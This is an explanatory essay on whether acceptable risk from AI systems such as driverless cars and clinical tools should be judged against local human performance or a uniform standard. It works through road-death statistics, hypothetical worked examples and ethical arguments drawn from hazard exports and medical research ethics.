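# Should acceptable AI risk be set relative to local human baselines?

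## What it means to judge AI against local human performance

Acceptable risk is the amount of harm that a society, or a regulator acting for it, will tolerate from an activity in return for its benefits. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, help clinicians diagnose patients and help police identify suspects. People also do this work, and cause some harm when they do it badly, so a regulator can judge a system against the people it would replace or assist. But human performance differs widely from place to place, so the same system may be safer than the people who do the job in one country and more dangerous than those in another. Regulators then have to decide whether permission to deploy a system should vary by place or one standard should apply everywhere.

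Road traffic shows how large the differences are. According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global status report on road safety 2023* (2023), crashes in 2021 killed 21 people per 100,000 in low-income countries, 16 in both lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, and 8 in high-income countries. The United Nations' *Improving global road safety* (2026) still uses the 2023 report as the baseline for its targets. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) gives a newer count of 1.16 million deaths worldwide in 2025, but no rates by income group.

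Suppose a company offers a driverless car with which a country would have 12 road deaths a year per 100,000 people if the car did all of its driving. That is 9 fewer than in an average low-income country today, but 4 more than in an average high-income country. May the company sell the car in the low-income country if the high-income country would be right to reject it?

### The rules in symbols

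Let *r* be the risk of an AI system in some place, counted for instance in deaths per billion kilometres driven. Let *b* be the *local baseline*: the rate of harm that people in that place face now from the human practice the system would replace or assist. A *relative threshold* permits a system if its risk is no higher than that of some *comparator*, meaning whatever the regulator compares the system with. With the local baseline as comparator, the rule is:

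permit if *r* ≤ *b*

A *uniform threshold* is one limit on risk, *c*, that applies everywhere, whatever the local baseline:

permit if *r* ≤ *c*

A mixed rule requires both:

permit if *r* ≤ *b* and *r* ≤ *c*

Where human practice is already safe, *b* is below *c* and the mixed rule works like the local one. Where human practice is dangerous, *c* is lower and limits the risk that the local rule would otherwise allow. Transport regulators have a standard similar to the local rule, called *positive risk balance*, which requires a new system to cause less harm overall than the human practice it replaces. Critics of the local rule usually object that it creates a *double standard*, because people in one place have to accept a risk, or a quality of service, that a regulator would refuse for people elsewhere.

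The risk *r* depends on place as much as *b* does. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) lists driver behaviour, unsafe roads, unsafe vehicles, weak enforcement and slow or poor care after a crash among the causes of road deaths. An AI driver replaces only the driver (and perhaps the vehicle). It drives on the same unlit roads, and the people it hits wait for the same ambulances. Cullinan's *World Commits to Cut Traffic Deaths* (2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre, that better trauma care could save more than 200,000 lives a year in low- and middle-income countries. A crash record from a rich city is therefore a bad guide to what *r* would be in a poor one, and a regulator who compares *r* from the rich city with *b* from the poor one will make the AI look safer than it would be there.

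### How well anyone knows the baseline

For roads, *b* is least certain in the countries where a relative threshold would make the most difference. *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* (van der Lubbe, Moberg and colleagues, 2026) combines clinical records, death registers and police reports from 204 countries and territories. Its estimate for high-income countries is 7.5 deaths per 100,000 people, close to the WHO figure of 8. For low-income countries its estimate is 43.8, with an uncertainty interval from 31.7 to 56.0. That is about twice the WHO figure of 21, which falls well below the interval. Some of the gap may come from adjustment for age, but a regulator still has to choose a baseline. A car that would leave 30 deaths per 100,000 people would fail against the WHO baseline but pass easily against the newer study's.

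Official counts make matters worse. WHO estimates about twice as many road deaths worldwide as governments report. Ethiopia's government counted 4,597 road deaths in 2018, but the philosopher Abebe, drawing on WHO's estimates, notes in *The morality of driving Personal motor vehicles in Ethiopia* that the true number could be six times as high. A regulator in Addis Ababa who took *b* from police records might hold an AI driver to a limit six times stricter than a colleague who took it from WHO.

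The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Per person, the road death rate in the 2023 report is a little over two and a half times as high in low-income countries as in high-income ones. But low-income countries have 13% of the world's road deaths with less than 1% of its motor vehicles, while high-income countries have 8% of the deaths with 28% of the vehicles, so the gap per vehicle is more than 45-fold. Neither unit is quite right for judging a driver, because deaths per person also depend on how much people travel, and deaths per vehicle on how far each vehicle goes and how many people walk near it. Deaths per kilometre are a better measure, so the example further on uses them.

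Baselines also change over time. According to Cullinan, road mortality rose by 48.5% in Ghana and by 13.2% in the United States between 2010 and 2023. A relative threshold pegged to those rates would have risen by about half in Ghana without anyone there deciding to accept more risk from machines. A regulator can avoid this by fixing *b* at its value in a chosen year, but the threshold then becomes outdated if human drivers improve.

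### Four things to compare a system with

A regulator might compare AI with the average local human, a competent human, the best practice anywhere, or no service at all. Each choice yields a different risk threshold, even in the same place.

In a hypothetical rural clinic, of every 1,000 patients who arrive with a severe infection, 300 would die without treatment, 120 die in the care of the average clinician there, 70 would die in the care of a clinician who followed the guidelines, and 20 would die in the best hospital in the world. If 100 of the same patients would die with an AI tool, the tool passes when compared with no treatment or the average local clinician, but fails when compared with a clinician who followed the guidelines or the best hospital.

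Average practice can fall far short of competent practice. *Quality of care* (Akachi and Kruk, 2016), a review of how health systems measure quality, cites a study in India in which only 11 of 201 private practitioners followed the diagnostic standards for tuberculosis. In another study, from public clinics in Malawi, nearly a third of outpatients received the wrong malaria treatment. A tool could match the average practitioner in the Indian study and still perform poorly, but it would have to be good to match the 11 who followed the standards. The 2026 United Nations rules on automated driving use a similar comparator, the *competent and careful human driver*, rather than the average driver.

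People who say that something is better than nothing are often comparing it with no service. Akachi and Kruk report the argument that less effective care is ethically acceptable where the alternative is no care, but add that the care must still benefit the patient substantially. The condition matters because a tool that saves one patient in the invented clinic and loses 299 is also better than no care. This comparator usually gives the loosest of the four thresholds in medicine, but it can give the strictest on the road, because a journey that isn't made causes no road deaths. To use it sensibly for road travel, a regulator would have to count what the traveller loses by staying at home, or the danger of the motorcycle the traveller takes instead.

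If the comparator is the best practice anywhere, Norway is a natural candidate for road safety. It had 1.6 road deaths per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, the lowest rate among the 32 countries in a European comparison described in UKROEd's *Norway hailed ‘safest in Europe’ but warning of more to do*. The United States, also a rich country, had almost 12 per 100,000 that year, according to Zipper (2026), in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric*. A threshold at the Norwegian level would therefore be demanding for Americans as well as Ethiopians, and it would be the same number for both. This makes a relative threshold based on the best practice anywhere a uniform threshold, with *c* set by whoever currently does best. The dispute between local and uniform standards is thus partly about which comparator to use, and two people who both say that AI should be "at least as safe as a human"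 may disagree about nearly every case.

### A worked example

In this invented example, human driving kills 4 people per billion kilometres in country A, 10 in country B and 25 in country C. A driverless system, X, kills 6 in all three. Treating X as equally dangerous everywhere simplifies the arithmetic, but the assumption is false for the reasons above.

A uniform limit of 4, the level that human drivers reach in A, bars X everywhere. This protects people in A, where X would kill 2 more people per billion kilometres than human drivers do. But it also prevents X from saving 4 lives per billion kilometres in B and 19 in C. On these facts the local rule looks clearly better, because it keeps X out of A and allows it in B and C, where it would save lives.

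A second hypothetical system, Y, is cheaper to build and kills 20 people per billion kilometres. It passes the local rule only in C, where it saves 5 lives over the same distance. If C will never get another system, those 5 lives are a gain. But if the maker could send X and instead sends Y because it is cheaper and legal there under the local rule, 14 more people die per billion kilometres than would have died with X.

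A mixed rule can block this. With a cap of 10, X may run in B and C, and Y may run nowhere.

| Rule | Where X (6 deaths) may run | Where Y (20 deaths) may run |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, *c* = 4 | nowhere | nowhere |
| Uniform, *c* = 10 | A, B and C | nowhere |
| Local, *r* ≤ *b* | B and C | C |
| Mixed, *c* = 10 | B and C | nowhere |

The looser uniform limit of 10 allows X in A, where it does net harm, while the mixed rule keeps it out. The mixed rule would give the same result here with any cap from 6 to just below 20. But a regulator who must set the cap before anyone has built X cannot know that range, and a cap of 5 would keep X out of B and C and again leave all 23 lives unsaved.

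Whether C should bar Y depends on how likely the maker is to send X instead. If that probability is *p*, barring Y saves an expected 19*p* lives per billion kilometres, while letting Y in saves 5. Barring Y is better if *p* is above 5/19, or about 26%. Below that, the ban leads to more deaths in C, on average, than letting Y in.

The used-car trade gives some reason to take Y seriously. According to a 2020 study cited by Abebe, the European Union, Japan and the United States exported 14 million used light vehicles between 2015 and 2018, mostly to developing countries. Most of the roughly 35,000 vehicles that went from the Netherlands to West Africa in 2017 and 2018 were 16 to 20 years old, and most had no valid roadworthiness certificate. Sellers evidently ship older and worse machines to places that will take them. But no rule like *r* ≤ *b* governs this trade, and price alone might explain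 it. Buyers who could not afford a newer car may also have had no X to lose.

### What the averages hide

Both *r* and *b* are averages, and a system can improve the average while it makes some people worse off.

One difficulty is deciding how large an area counts as local. Suppose human drivers in C kill 12 people per billion kilometres in the capital, 35 in the countryside and 25 overall. Y passes on the national figure. But if its maker runs it only in the capital, where the paying customers are, it kills 8 more people per billion kilometres than the drivers it replaces. Real road deaths are also concentrated in certain places. *The impact on public health*, part of a manual from the World Road Association (PIARC), reports that about two-thirds of India's road deaths occur on national and state highways, which make up 6% of the network. A driverless taxi that keeps to quiet streets should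 not get credit for beating an average raised by highway deaths. Risk also varies with income. WHO notes that even in high-income countries, poorer people are more likely to be in a crash.

The average also mixes the users of a system with bystanders. Suppose the 25 deaths in C consist of 15 people inside vehicles and 10 on foot. Y might cut the deaths inside vehicles to 5 and raise those on foot to 15. Y passes because the total falls to 20, but deaths rise by half among pedestrians, who, unlike the passengers, did not choose the ride. In Addis Ababa, where pedestrians make up 80% of road deaths, a regulator who looked only at the total could easily miss such a shift. Abebe analyses these cases with a model from the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson, which distinguishes three roles that can overlap, namely deciding on a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. The troubling combinations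 are people who decide and benefit without being exposed, and people who are exposed but neither decide nor benefit. Neither *r* nor *b* contains this information, so a regulator who cares about it needs separate figures for each group, or a further condition that no group's risk may rise.

Local baselines are harder to apply when an AI system's effects cross national borders. On the roads, the danger mostly stays in the country that gave permission, though some of the people who decide and profit are abroad. Abebe counts foreign manufacturers, exporters and governments among those who benefit from driving in Ethiopia without facing its risks. With other AI systems, the danger can also cross borders. A model that helps someone in country C write malicious software can harm a hospital in country A, so permission based on C's baseline exposes patients who live under a different one. It is hard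 to say whose baseline *b* should be for such systems, and AI developers tend to speak instead of *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it.

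## The moral arguments for local and for uniform standards

The moral arguments on both sides are older than AI. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers developed most of them in disputes over asbestos factories, pesticide exports, sweatshops and medical research. In each dispute, companies or researchers from a rich country offered people in a poor country something worse than they would have offered at home, though possibly better than what those people already had. Four of the arguments favour a local baseline and five favour a uniform standard.

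In the invented worked example about cars, human drivers in country C kill 25 people per billion kilometres. System X would kill 6, and the cheaper system Y would kill 20.

### The benefit argument

If Y is the only driverless car that anyone will sell in C, refusing it leads to 5 more deaths per billion kilometres than accepting it. Regulators should not leave people worse off without a strong reason, and safer roads in richer countries don't help anyone in C. So the regulator should accept Y and, by the same reasoning, any other system with *r* below *b*.

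Ferlito and Mertes (2026), in *Is Digital Healthcare Better Than None?*, describe a person with high blood pressure in a low-income country where clinics are scarce and transport is expensive. A solar-powered monitor linked to a phone app could send daily readings and prompt a health worker to step in. Banning the monitor because it may fall short of a rich country's standards would not give the patient a doctor.

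The argument is weakest where a ban might lead to something better. In the worked example, banning Y saves lives on average if there is more than about a 26% chance that the maker would respond by sending X. The benefit of wider access can also be smaller than it looks. Akachi and Kruk cite studies from India, Malawi and Rwanda in which more women received antenatal care or gave birth in health facilities, but deaths of mothers and newborns did not fall, apparently because the care was poor. In Ghana, 68% of the women in one evaluation gave birth in a facility, but only an estimated 18% had high-quality care.

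A defender of the local rule can answer that disappointing results are a reason to measure *r* where the system will run rather than to change the comparator. The possibility of getting X is harder to answer, because *r* ≤ *b* doesn't account for it. But if no better system is coming and Y's benefit is real, it is hard to see what people in C gain from a refusal.

### "Ought implies can"

Philosophers use the phrase "ought implies can" for the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A rural clinic with one nurse cannot match the best hospital in the world, so it has no duty to. A regulator therefore should not reject an AI tool for the clinic because the tool falls short of that hospital.

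Ferlito and Mertes quote a version of this argument from Solomon Benatar, who wrote in 2002 about medical research in developing countries. Researchers had been divided on the subject since the HIV trials of the 1990s. Benatar held that standards of care in trials should not be "set at levels that are impossible to achieve", but he added in the same sentence that researchers should not deny participants better care than their country offers if the study could provide it. He thought unequal standards were unfair and wanted people to narrow the gap wherever they could in the absence of larger reforms.

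What is possible depends on who is acting. The nurse cannot provide better care, but the company that sells the tool might be able to improve it cheaply, and rich governments could pay for much more. On Benatar's view, a company has a duty to do as much as it can, which may be much more than matching the local baseline.

The principle also rules out fewer comparisons than its supporters sometimes suggest. In the invented clinic from the previous section, the average clinician loses 120 of every 1,000 patients, one who followed the guidelines would lose 70, and the AI tool would lose 100. The best hospital is not a fair comparison if it is out of reach, but a clinician who follows the guidelines still is if training could produce such clinicians. Supporters of the tool can reply that training takes years and the tool is available now. That is a good reason to accept 100 deaths per 1,000 patients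 this year, but a weaker reason to accept them in ten years.

### Safety and other needs

Safety costs money, and poor people have other urgent uses for it. If they would rather spend their next dollar on food or school fees than on a slightly safer taxi, a rule that makes them pay for the safer taxi leaves them worse off in their own view. So a lower safety standard may be right where people are poorer.

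Economists put numbers on such choices with the *value of a statistical life*, which is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in risk

If 100,000 people would each pay 50 dollars to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay 5 million dollars, and on average one fewer of them would die. Their willingness to pay implies a value of 5 million dollars per death avoided. This figure only describes how people trade money against very small risks, so it doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for 5 million dollars.

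People with less money usually pay less. A common formula for carrying the value from a rich country to a poor one is:

*V*(poor) = *V*(rich) × (income in poor country ÷ income in rich country)^*e*

The exponent *e* measures how strongly payments depend on income. If income in the poor country is a twentieth of that in the rich one and *e* is 1, people there would pay 2.50 dollars for the same cut in risk, and the value would fall from 5 million dollars to 250,000 dollars. If *e* is 1.5, the value would fall to about 56,000 dollars.

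Now suppose X costs one cent more per kilometre than Y. Over a billion kilometres, X costs an extra 10 million dollars and saves 14 more lives, at about 714,000 dollars each. A regulator who values a statistical life at 5 million dollars should choose X, and one who values it at 250,000 should choose Y. Both apply the same test, and neither has to believe that some lives matter less than others.

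The money might save more lives elsewhere. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that opposes much regulation, summarises the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that "wealthier is healthier". Richer people buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often, so an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer. Wildavsky wanted every such rule to save more people than it kills. If a vaccination programme in C could save a life for 20,000 dollars, the 10 million dollars that X costs would save 500 people there, compared with 14 on the road.

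Critics dispute whether the value of a statistical life should rise with income. How much people would pay to reduce a risk depends on how much money they have, so a low figure may reflect only their poverty. If regulators base safety standards on that figure, people who already have less also get less protection because of it. Governments often avoid this within their own countries. The US Department of Transportation, for example, uses one value for all Americans, whatever they earn.

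Defenders can reply that the two cases differ in who pays. When a government spends common taxes on safety at a single value, richer people help pay for poor people's protection. Passengers in C would get no such help if a rule made them pay for X. This reply seems right if the people at risk would pay for the extra safety themselves and would keep the money saved by going without it. But Y's savings go to its passengers and its maker, not to the pedestrians it hits, and they might not spend the money on vaccines. The argument is also much weaker if the maker or a donor would pay for X.

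### Self-government

The people who live with a risk and its benefits should be the ones to weigh them. They usually live in one country and have a government to act for them, so that government should decide which AI systems to allow, rather than a foreign regulator or company.

The United States briefly adopted this view as policy for hazardous exports. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Exporting trouble. Products banned in US often resurface abroad*, President Carter signed an order in January 1981, days before he left office, under which American officials would give an importing country full information about a product's hazards and US restrictions on it. The country could then accept or reject the product. President Reagan soon rescinded the order, but some narrower rules survived. According to a 1984 article in Multinational Monitor, half a dozen US laws required exporters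 of banned or restricted products to notify the importing government or get its consent. The article calls such rules only a partial answer for developing countries.

Some people who wanted importing countries to choose still supported something close to the mixed rule, with local choice up to a limit that applies to everyone. An essay in *The Export of Hazard* would leave the decision to the importing country where a product carries a known risk but also meets a real demand, and would ban exports where the potential for harm is too great. The essay's example is children's sleepwear treated with TRIS, a flame retardant. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission took the sleepwear off the American market after tests found that the body could absorb TRIS and that TRIS might cause cancer. The commission then moved to ban its export.

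A government's consent may also be a poor substitute for the consent of its people. In *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020) examine the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, which leave much to local judgement. The guidelines rely on well-functioning democracies to notice and correct harm, and many countries are not well-functioning democracies. Bærøe and colleagues add that people accept more risk from a new technology when their present situation is intolerable. They therefore want shared rules that do not depend on context, at least until countries have had a chance to build protected institutions of their own. They would also have rich countries compensate poor ones for any useful tools these rules deny them, for instance by paying to train more health workers.

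But an international committee may be even less accountable to the people of a poor country than their own flawed government is. If the committee bans the tool and the rich countries don't pay for health workers, patients will have neither.

Road risks also raise a problem of individual consent. *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* (Hughes, 2018) describes a disagreement among ethicists about dangerous jobs. Some think such a job is acceptable if workers know the risks and agree to them, while others think employers must also pay fairly for the danger. A pedestrian in C has neither agreed to Y nor been paid for it, so the justification for exposing them to Y depends entirely on the government's decision.

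Self-government is a reason to let a country set its own threshold, but it doesn't determine what that threshold should be. Country C might choose its own baseline, a stricter limit, or the European rules. Self-government is therefore a reason to reject a uniform threshold only when outsiders impose it.

### Shue on exporting hazards

The philosopher Henry Shue made an influential case against double standards in "Exporting Hazards" (1981). He wrote about firms that moved dangerous work abroad, including American companies that processed asbestos in Mexico without the protection that US rules required. His central premise is that no company may inflict serious harm on people to hold down its costs. A company that moves a hazard abroad to avoid paying for safety does this, and moving it doesn't change what happens to the workers. On this view, the company acts wrongly even if local law allows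 it.

Shue was concerned with harms like those of asbestos, which damages the body irreversibly and can kill. The harm was likely, and it was harder to foresee or detect than necessary because employers did not give workers the warnings they could have, and workers seldom saw a doctor who might have found the disease early. Shue also doubted that poor countries could solve the problem alone. They compete for foreign investment, so a government that demands expensive protection may lose a factory to a neighbour that does not. This weakens the argument from self-government, because a country may accept a lower standard than it would choose if its neighbours had to follow the same rule.

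One objection to Shue's premise is that every society lets companies impose some risk to save money. No car is as safe as it would be if price did not matter, and rich countries permit pollution that will kill a few people. If raising the chance of someone's death by one in a million counts as inflicting harm, nearly all industry is wrong. The premise must therefore apply only above some level of risk. A supporter can accept this and say that the level, whatever it is, should be the same on both sides of the border, which gives the uniform threshold, *r* ≤ *c*.

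Shue's principle is harder to apply to AI, because the asbestos plants exposed workers to a new hazard, whereas Y reduces road deaths in C. The principle fits better if the maker has already built X and then removes a sensor for the market in C to save a cent per kilometre. The 14 extra deaths would then result from cutting costs, as in the asbestos case. A maker who also left out crash recording would make the harm harder to detect than it had to be.

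Companies have been reluctant to defend double standards openly. According to the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia (2011), the largest American and British chemical companies denied having a policy of protecting people differently in different countries, but many outsiders doubted that this was true in practice. *Captain Planet Takes On Hazard Transfer* (2009) describes a test from business ethics that would allow some differences. Under this test, an American manager should ask whether a practice abroad would be acceptable in the United States if the United States were at a similar stage of economic development. The test would excuse differences due to poverty alone, but not a manager's decision to withhold a safer product that the poorer country could afford.

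### The unjust baseline

The worse off people are, the easier it is to offer them an improvement. If human drivers in C killed 40 people per billion kilometres instead of 25, a self-driving car that killed 39 would pass the local test. This is troubling if wrongdoing by others helped make the roads so dangerous. The argument from an unjust baseline is that nobody may justify a lower standard by pointing to harm that injustice produced. Injustice accounts for part of the harm in poor countries, so on this argument their baselines cannot justify lower standards for AI.

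The factual premise has a good deal of support. Ferlito and Mertes attribute poor health care in low-income countries partly to underfunded public systems, drug monopolies and the departure of trained staff for richer countries. Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, writes that rich states have long been able to impose unequal terms on poor states because they rarely needed poor states' willing cooperation. The used-car trade may also have made roads more dangerous. If old cars exported to West Africa have raised the death rate there, a relative threshold now gives the exporting countries' carmakers a looser limit in the region, partly because of what their countries sold before.

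But refusing a useful system does not undo the injustice, and the refusal hurts the people whom the injustice has already harmed. It is also not always wrong to benefit from someone else's injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives an example from the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in which an arsonist burns down a house and a contractor rebuilds it at the normal price. The contractor profits from the crime but does not wrong the owner.

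The reply is that the contractor builds a proper house. If he offered a shack because anything is better than ashes, his innocence of the fire would be a weaker defence, and an arsonist who made the same offer would have no defence. This suggests that the injustice of the baseline matters most for deciding who should pay to improve on it. A company or country that helped cause the danger has a duty to do more than narrowly beat *b*. Even if nobody performs that duty, a regulator in C should not necessarily refuse the narrow improvement.

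### Wertheimer's puzzle about exploitation

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer noticed that it need not leave the victim worse off. In the encyclopedia's example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water. The hiker values her life at far more than 1,000 dollars, so she gains from the sale and agrees to it willingly. Most people think the seller has wronged her, but they might not blame a stranger who never went to the desert and so gave her nothing. These judgments raise the question of how helping someone on unfair terms can be worse than not helping at all.

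Wertheimer called the seller's defence the *nonworseness claim*, although he did not accept it. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, quotes his wording of the seller's reasoning: "it can't be seriously wrong for me to engage in an unfair transaction". The claim is that a deal between *A* and *B* cannot be worse than no deal if *A* has a right not to deal with *B*, both agree to the deal, both gain and nobody else suffers. The maker of Y could likewise argue that because it has no duty to sell cars in C, and people there are safer with Y than without it, nobody can complain that Y is worse than X.

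Critics answer by comparing Y with a fair deal instead of with no deal. Y saves 5 lives per billion kilometres compared with no deal, but a fair deal might be X at a price that still leaves the maker a profit, and Y leads to 14 more deaths over the same distance than X would. So the same sale can benefit people in C and also take unfair advantage of them. Whether it is unfair depends on what a fair deal would be, and philosophers have not agreed on a test for that.

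Critics who think such a sale is wrong need not want a ban. Faraci imagines an owner who pays an employee less than he needs to live on, although she could pay more and still make a profit. The job is still the employee's best option. Faraci describes a "Reasonable View", on which the owner acts wrongly but other people should not do anything that would lead her to withdraw the job. He thinks the nonworseness claim seems plausible because "worse" has two meanings. The employee's life would go worse without the job, but the owner may still act wrongly in offering it on those terms. Similarly, the maker of Y might act wrongly in withholding X while the regulator is right to let Y in.

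In *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, Richard replies that the Reasonable View does not completely defeat the defence of such deals. Defenders also rely on another of Wertheimer's ideas, that exploitation occurs when a defective market produces the wrong price. On that account, the maker of Y would not be exploiting anyone if many firms competed freely in C and Y was the best car that buyers there would pay for. *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019) accepts the core of the nonworseness defence but holds that many sweatshop workers are still wrongfully exploited, because multinational companies have positive duties to the global poor. If so, a company that stays out of C and does nothing for people there may also be failing in its duties.

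Whether a ban would work also depends on the market. According to the encyclopedia, banning an unfair price can help when the seller is a monopolist, who may prefer a fair price to no sale. It will not help in a highly competitive market, where sellers cannot afford to offer better terms. A ban is therefore most likely to raise the chance of getting X above 26% when the maker is a monopolist with a profitable version of X. A government could also make people less vulnerable to a bad offer, for instance by paying the extra cent per kilometre for X.

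The nonworseness claim is least convincing for systems that endanger bystanders, because it applies only to deals that harm no third parties. If Y raises deaths among pedestrians, it fails this condition even if total deaths fall. A diagnostic tool might meet the condition, but only if patients understand what they are getting. Ferlito and Mertes report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Ugandan telemedicine services rarely told patients about the services' limits.

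### New deaths and old ones

Many people believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Faraci mentions the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five others. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, even though more people would live. If a regulator who approves an AI system shares responsibility for the deaths it causes, while one who refuses it only fails to prevent other deaths, then a small net saving of lives may not justify approval.

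Suppose that a death the system causes counts *w* times as much as a death it prevents. Let *k* be the number of people who would die either way. Then *r* − *k* people die only because of the system and *b* − *k* people live only because of it, which gives the rule:

permit if *w*(*r* − *k*) ≤ *b* − *k*

When *w* is 1, this is the same as *r* ≤ *b*. If Y's 20 victims in C would all have survived with human drivers, *k* is 0 and Y passes only if *w* is at most 1.25. X passes with any *w* up to about 4.2. If 15 of Y's victims would have died anyway, Y causes 5 new deaths and prevents 10, so it passes with any *w* up to 2. A moderate weight on new deaths therefore favours systems that beat the baseline by a wide margin and systems that make few mistakes people would not have made.

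But the surgeon chooses a patient who would otherwise have lived, while nobody knows in advance whom Y will kill. If Y lowers everyone's risk, each person in C has a selfish reason to accept it, and people accept vaccines with rare side effects for much the same reason. The distinction between killing and letting die may not apply on the roads, because human drivers also kill people and the state licenses them. A regulator who refuses Y therefore leaves the driving to licensed humans, who kill more people. The distinction matters more in medicine, where refusing a tool that sometimes makes errors may leave a disease untreated.

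The answer fails for anyone whose risk goes up. In one version of the example, Y makes passengers safer but kills more pedestrians. Those pedestrians have no selfish reason to accept Y, and their position is closer to that of the surgeon's patient.

### When temporary services stay

The last of the five arguments is that if a regulator accepts a second-best service while expecting a better one later, the better one may never come, because the second-best service removes the pressure to provide it. A system that helps people this year may then harm them over a decade, and a regulator who looks only at this year's baseline will miss the harm.

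In the clinic example, suppose the government plans to train clinicians to follow the guidelines, and the training will take effect in *T* years. Until then, the AI tool saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients each year by cutting deaths from 120 to 100. But if the tool leads the government to postpone the training by *d* years, 30 more patients per 1,000 die each year of the delay, because 100 die with the tool and 70 would have died with the trained clinicians. If patient numbers stay constant, the tool increases total deaths when 30*d* is greater than 20*T*, that is, when the delay is longer than two-thirds of the original wait. If the training was due in six years, the delay would have to exceed four years.

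Ferlito and Mertes offer some evidence that temporary services last. Uganda introduced several digital health tools in a hurry during the pandemic, and many became routine. Malawi's telephone health line, Chipatala Cha Pa Foni, began as a donor's pilot project, grew during the pandemic and later became part of the national health system. Ferlito and Mertes fear that such services make "good enough" care normal for poor people and draw money and political attention away from clinics.

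Their own examples are also evidence against this. By 2012, so many donors were funding digital health projects in Uganda that the government declared a moratorium. A review of mobile health projects in Malawi from 2010 to 2017 found that most pilots never expanded, mainly because they lacked government support and long-term planning. Many temporary services seem to disappear. A telephone line that lasts may do so because it is useful, and neither country's record shows that digital tools reduced spending on clinics. Cheap services can also improve, though Ferlito and Mertes point out that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The danger of delay is plausible, but its size is unknown, and in the clinic it has to be large to outweigh the benefit.

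### Ferlito and Mertes's middle way

Ferlito and Mertes argue that waiting for a just world would deny people the care they could have now, but that judging tools only by local conditions might make those conditions permanent. They reject both approaches and look for a middle way in early access programmes, which let patients who have run out of treatments take experimental drugs before regulators approve them.

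These programmes have strict conditions. The drug has usually passed a safety trial and another trial that gives early evidence that it works. Patients learn that the treatment is experimental, and health professionals supervise them. By contrast, digital tools in poor countries often reach users without clinical testing or independent oversight, and companies market them as finished products. The harm from these tools is also slower to appear, since it may come through missed diagnoses, leaked records or a gradual loss of trust rather than the visible illness a bad drug can cause.

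It is often unclear who should answer for that harm. In Uganda, broad disclaimers shift responsibility to users. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2019, but the office that enforces it began work only in 2021. In Malawi, people receiving HIV care feared that digital records would reveal their status to their communities, and they could not tell whether the government, donors, charities or software companies were responsible for protecting them.

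Ferlito and Mertes propose tiered approval, in which a regulator could give a tool conditional approval based on early evidence that it works. To keep the approval, the maker would have to continue evaluating the tool, monitor it in use, and commit to improving or replacing it if it performed poorly. Regulators would also check that tools support clinics and do not become an excuse for neglecting them. Companies would have to tell users about the limits of a tool, protect their data and accept responsibility for harm. Designers would have to consider people without phones or digital skills. In one Ugandan study, 87.3% of women with access to a mobile phone had attended health outreach visits, compared with 72.6% of women without, though differences in wealth or education might explain the gap.

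The proposal partly addresses each side's concerns. Patients get useful tools early, without anyone first having to meet an impossible standard. Countries can adapt the rules to their own needs, as Ferlito and Mertes think they should. Critics of double standards get honest information for patients, someone to hold responsible and a commitment to improvement. But the proposal does not specify what a tool must be better than, so the AI tool in the clinic might qualify or fail depending on which clinician the regulator compared it with. The proposal also depends on capable regulators. Ferlito and Mertes themselves doubt that Malawi can enforce its existing digital health strategy, so the country might need help from an international body or a foreign regulator to run a more demanding scheme.

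The comparison with drugs is weakest on how the arrangement ends. A company that offers a drug early normally hopes to have it approved for everyone, so early patients get the same product that others will get later. A digital tool for poor countries may never be approved elsewhere. A regulator could set an end point by adding a timetable to the mixed rule. In the clinic, the limit might start at 100 deaths per 1,000 patients and fall to 70 after five years, when a tool that was acceptable at first would have to match a clinician who follows the guidelines.

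Suppose, though, that after five years the tool has improved only to 90 deaths per 1,000 patients, and the average clinician still loses 120. Withdrawing the tool would result in 30 more deaths per 1,000 patients, so the benefit argument applies again, more strongly than at the start, when the tool saved only 20. The maker can foresee this and may doubt that the regulator will ever withdraw the tool, in which case the timetable gives the maker little reason to improve it. A penalty on the maker, such as a deposit that it loses if it misses the target, would be more credible. The regulator could then keep the tool in use and spend the deposit on training clinicians. But a large deposit might keep the maker out of a poor country unless a donor or a richer government shared the cost.

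## Medical trials in poorer countries and the dispute over standard of care

Medical researchers fought over local baselines in the late 1990s when deciding what to give the control groups in trials of a cheap treatment against HIV. Both sides appealed to the *standard of care*, which can mean either the treatment patients actually receive or the treatment doctors owe them. Much of the dispute came from the difference between the two.

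### The zidovudine trials

In 1994 American and French researchers announced that the drug zidovudine (AZT) reduced a mother's risk of passing HIV to her baby by about two-thirds. In their trial, 25.5% of babies became infected when the mother took a placebo and 8.3% when she took AZT. Doctors in rich countries soon adopted the regimen.

Few poor countries could provide this treatment. The philosopher Alex London describes the obstacles in *For the Common Good* (2022). A woman had to start tablets early in pregnancy and receive the drug through a drip during the birth, and her baby then took it for six weeks. She also had to feed the baby formula, because breast milk can carry HIV. But many women in the worst-affected places saw no clinic early in pregnancy and gave birth at home, and dirty water made formula dangerous. The treatment cost about 800 dollars per mother and child. *The Double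 Burden of HIV Infection and Tuberculosis in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Msamanga and Fawzi, 1997) reports that the region spent an average of 11 dollars per person a year on health. One treatment therefore cost as much as a year's health care for about 73 people.

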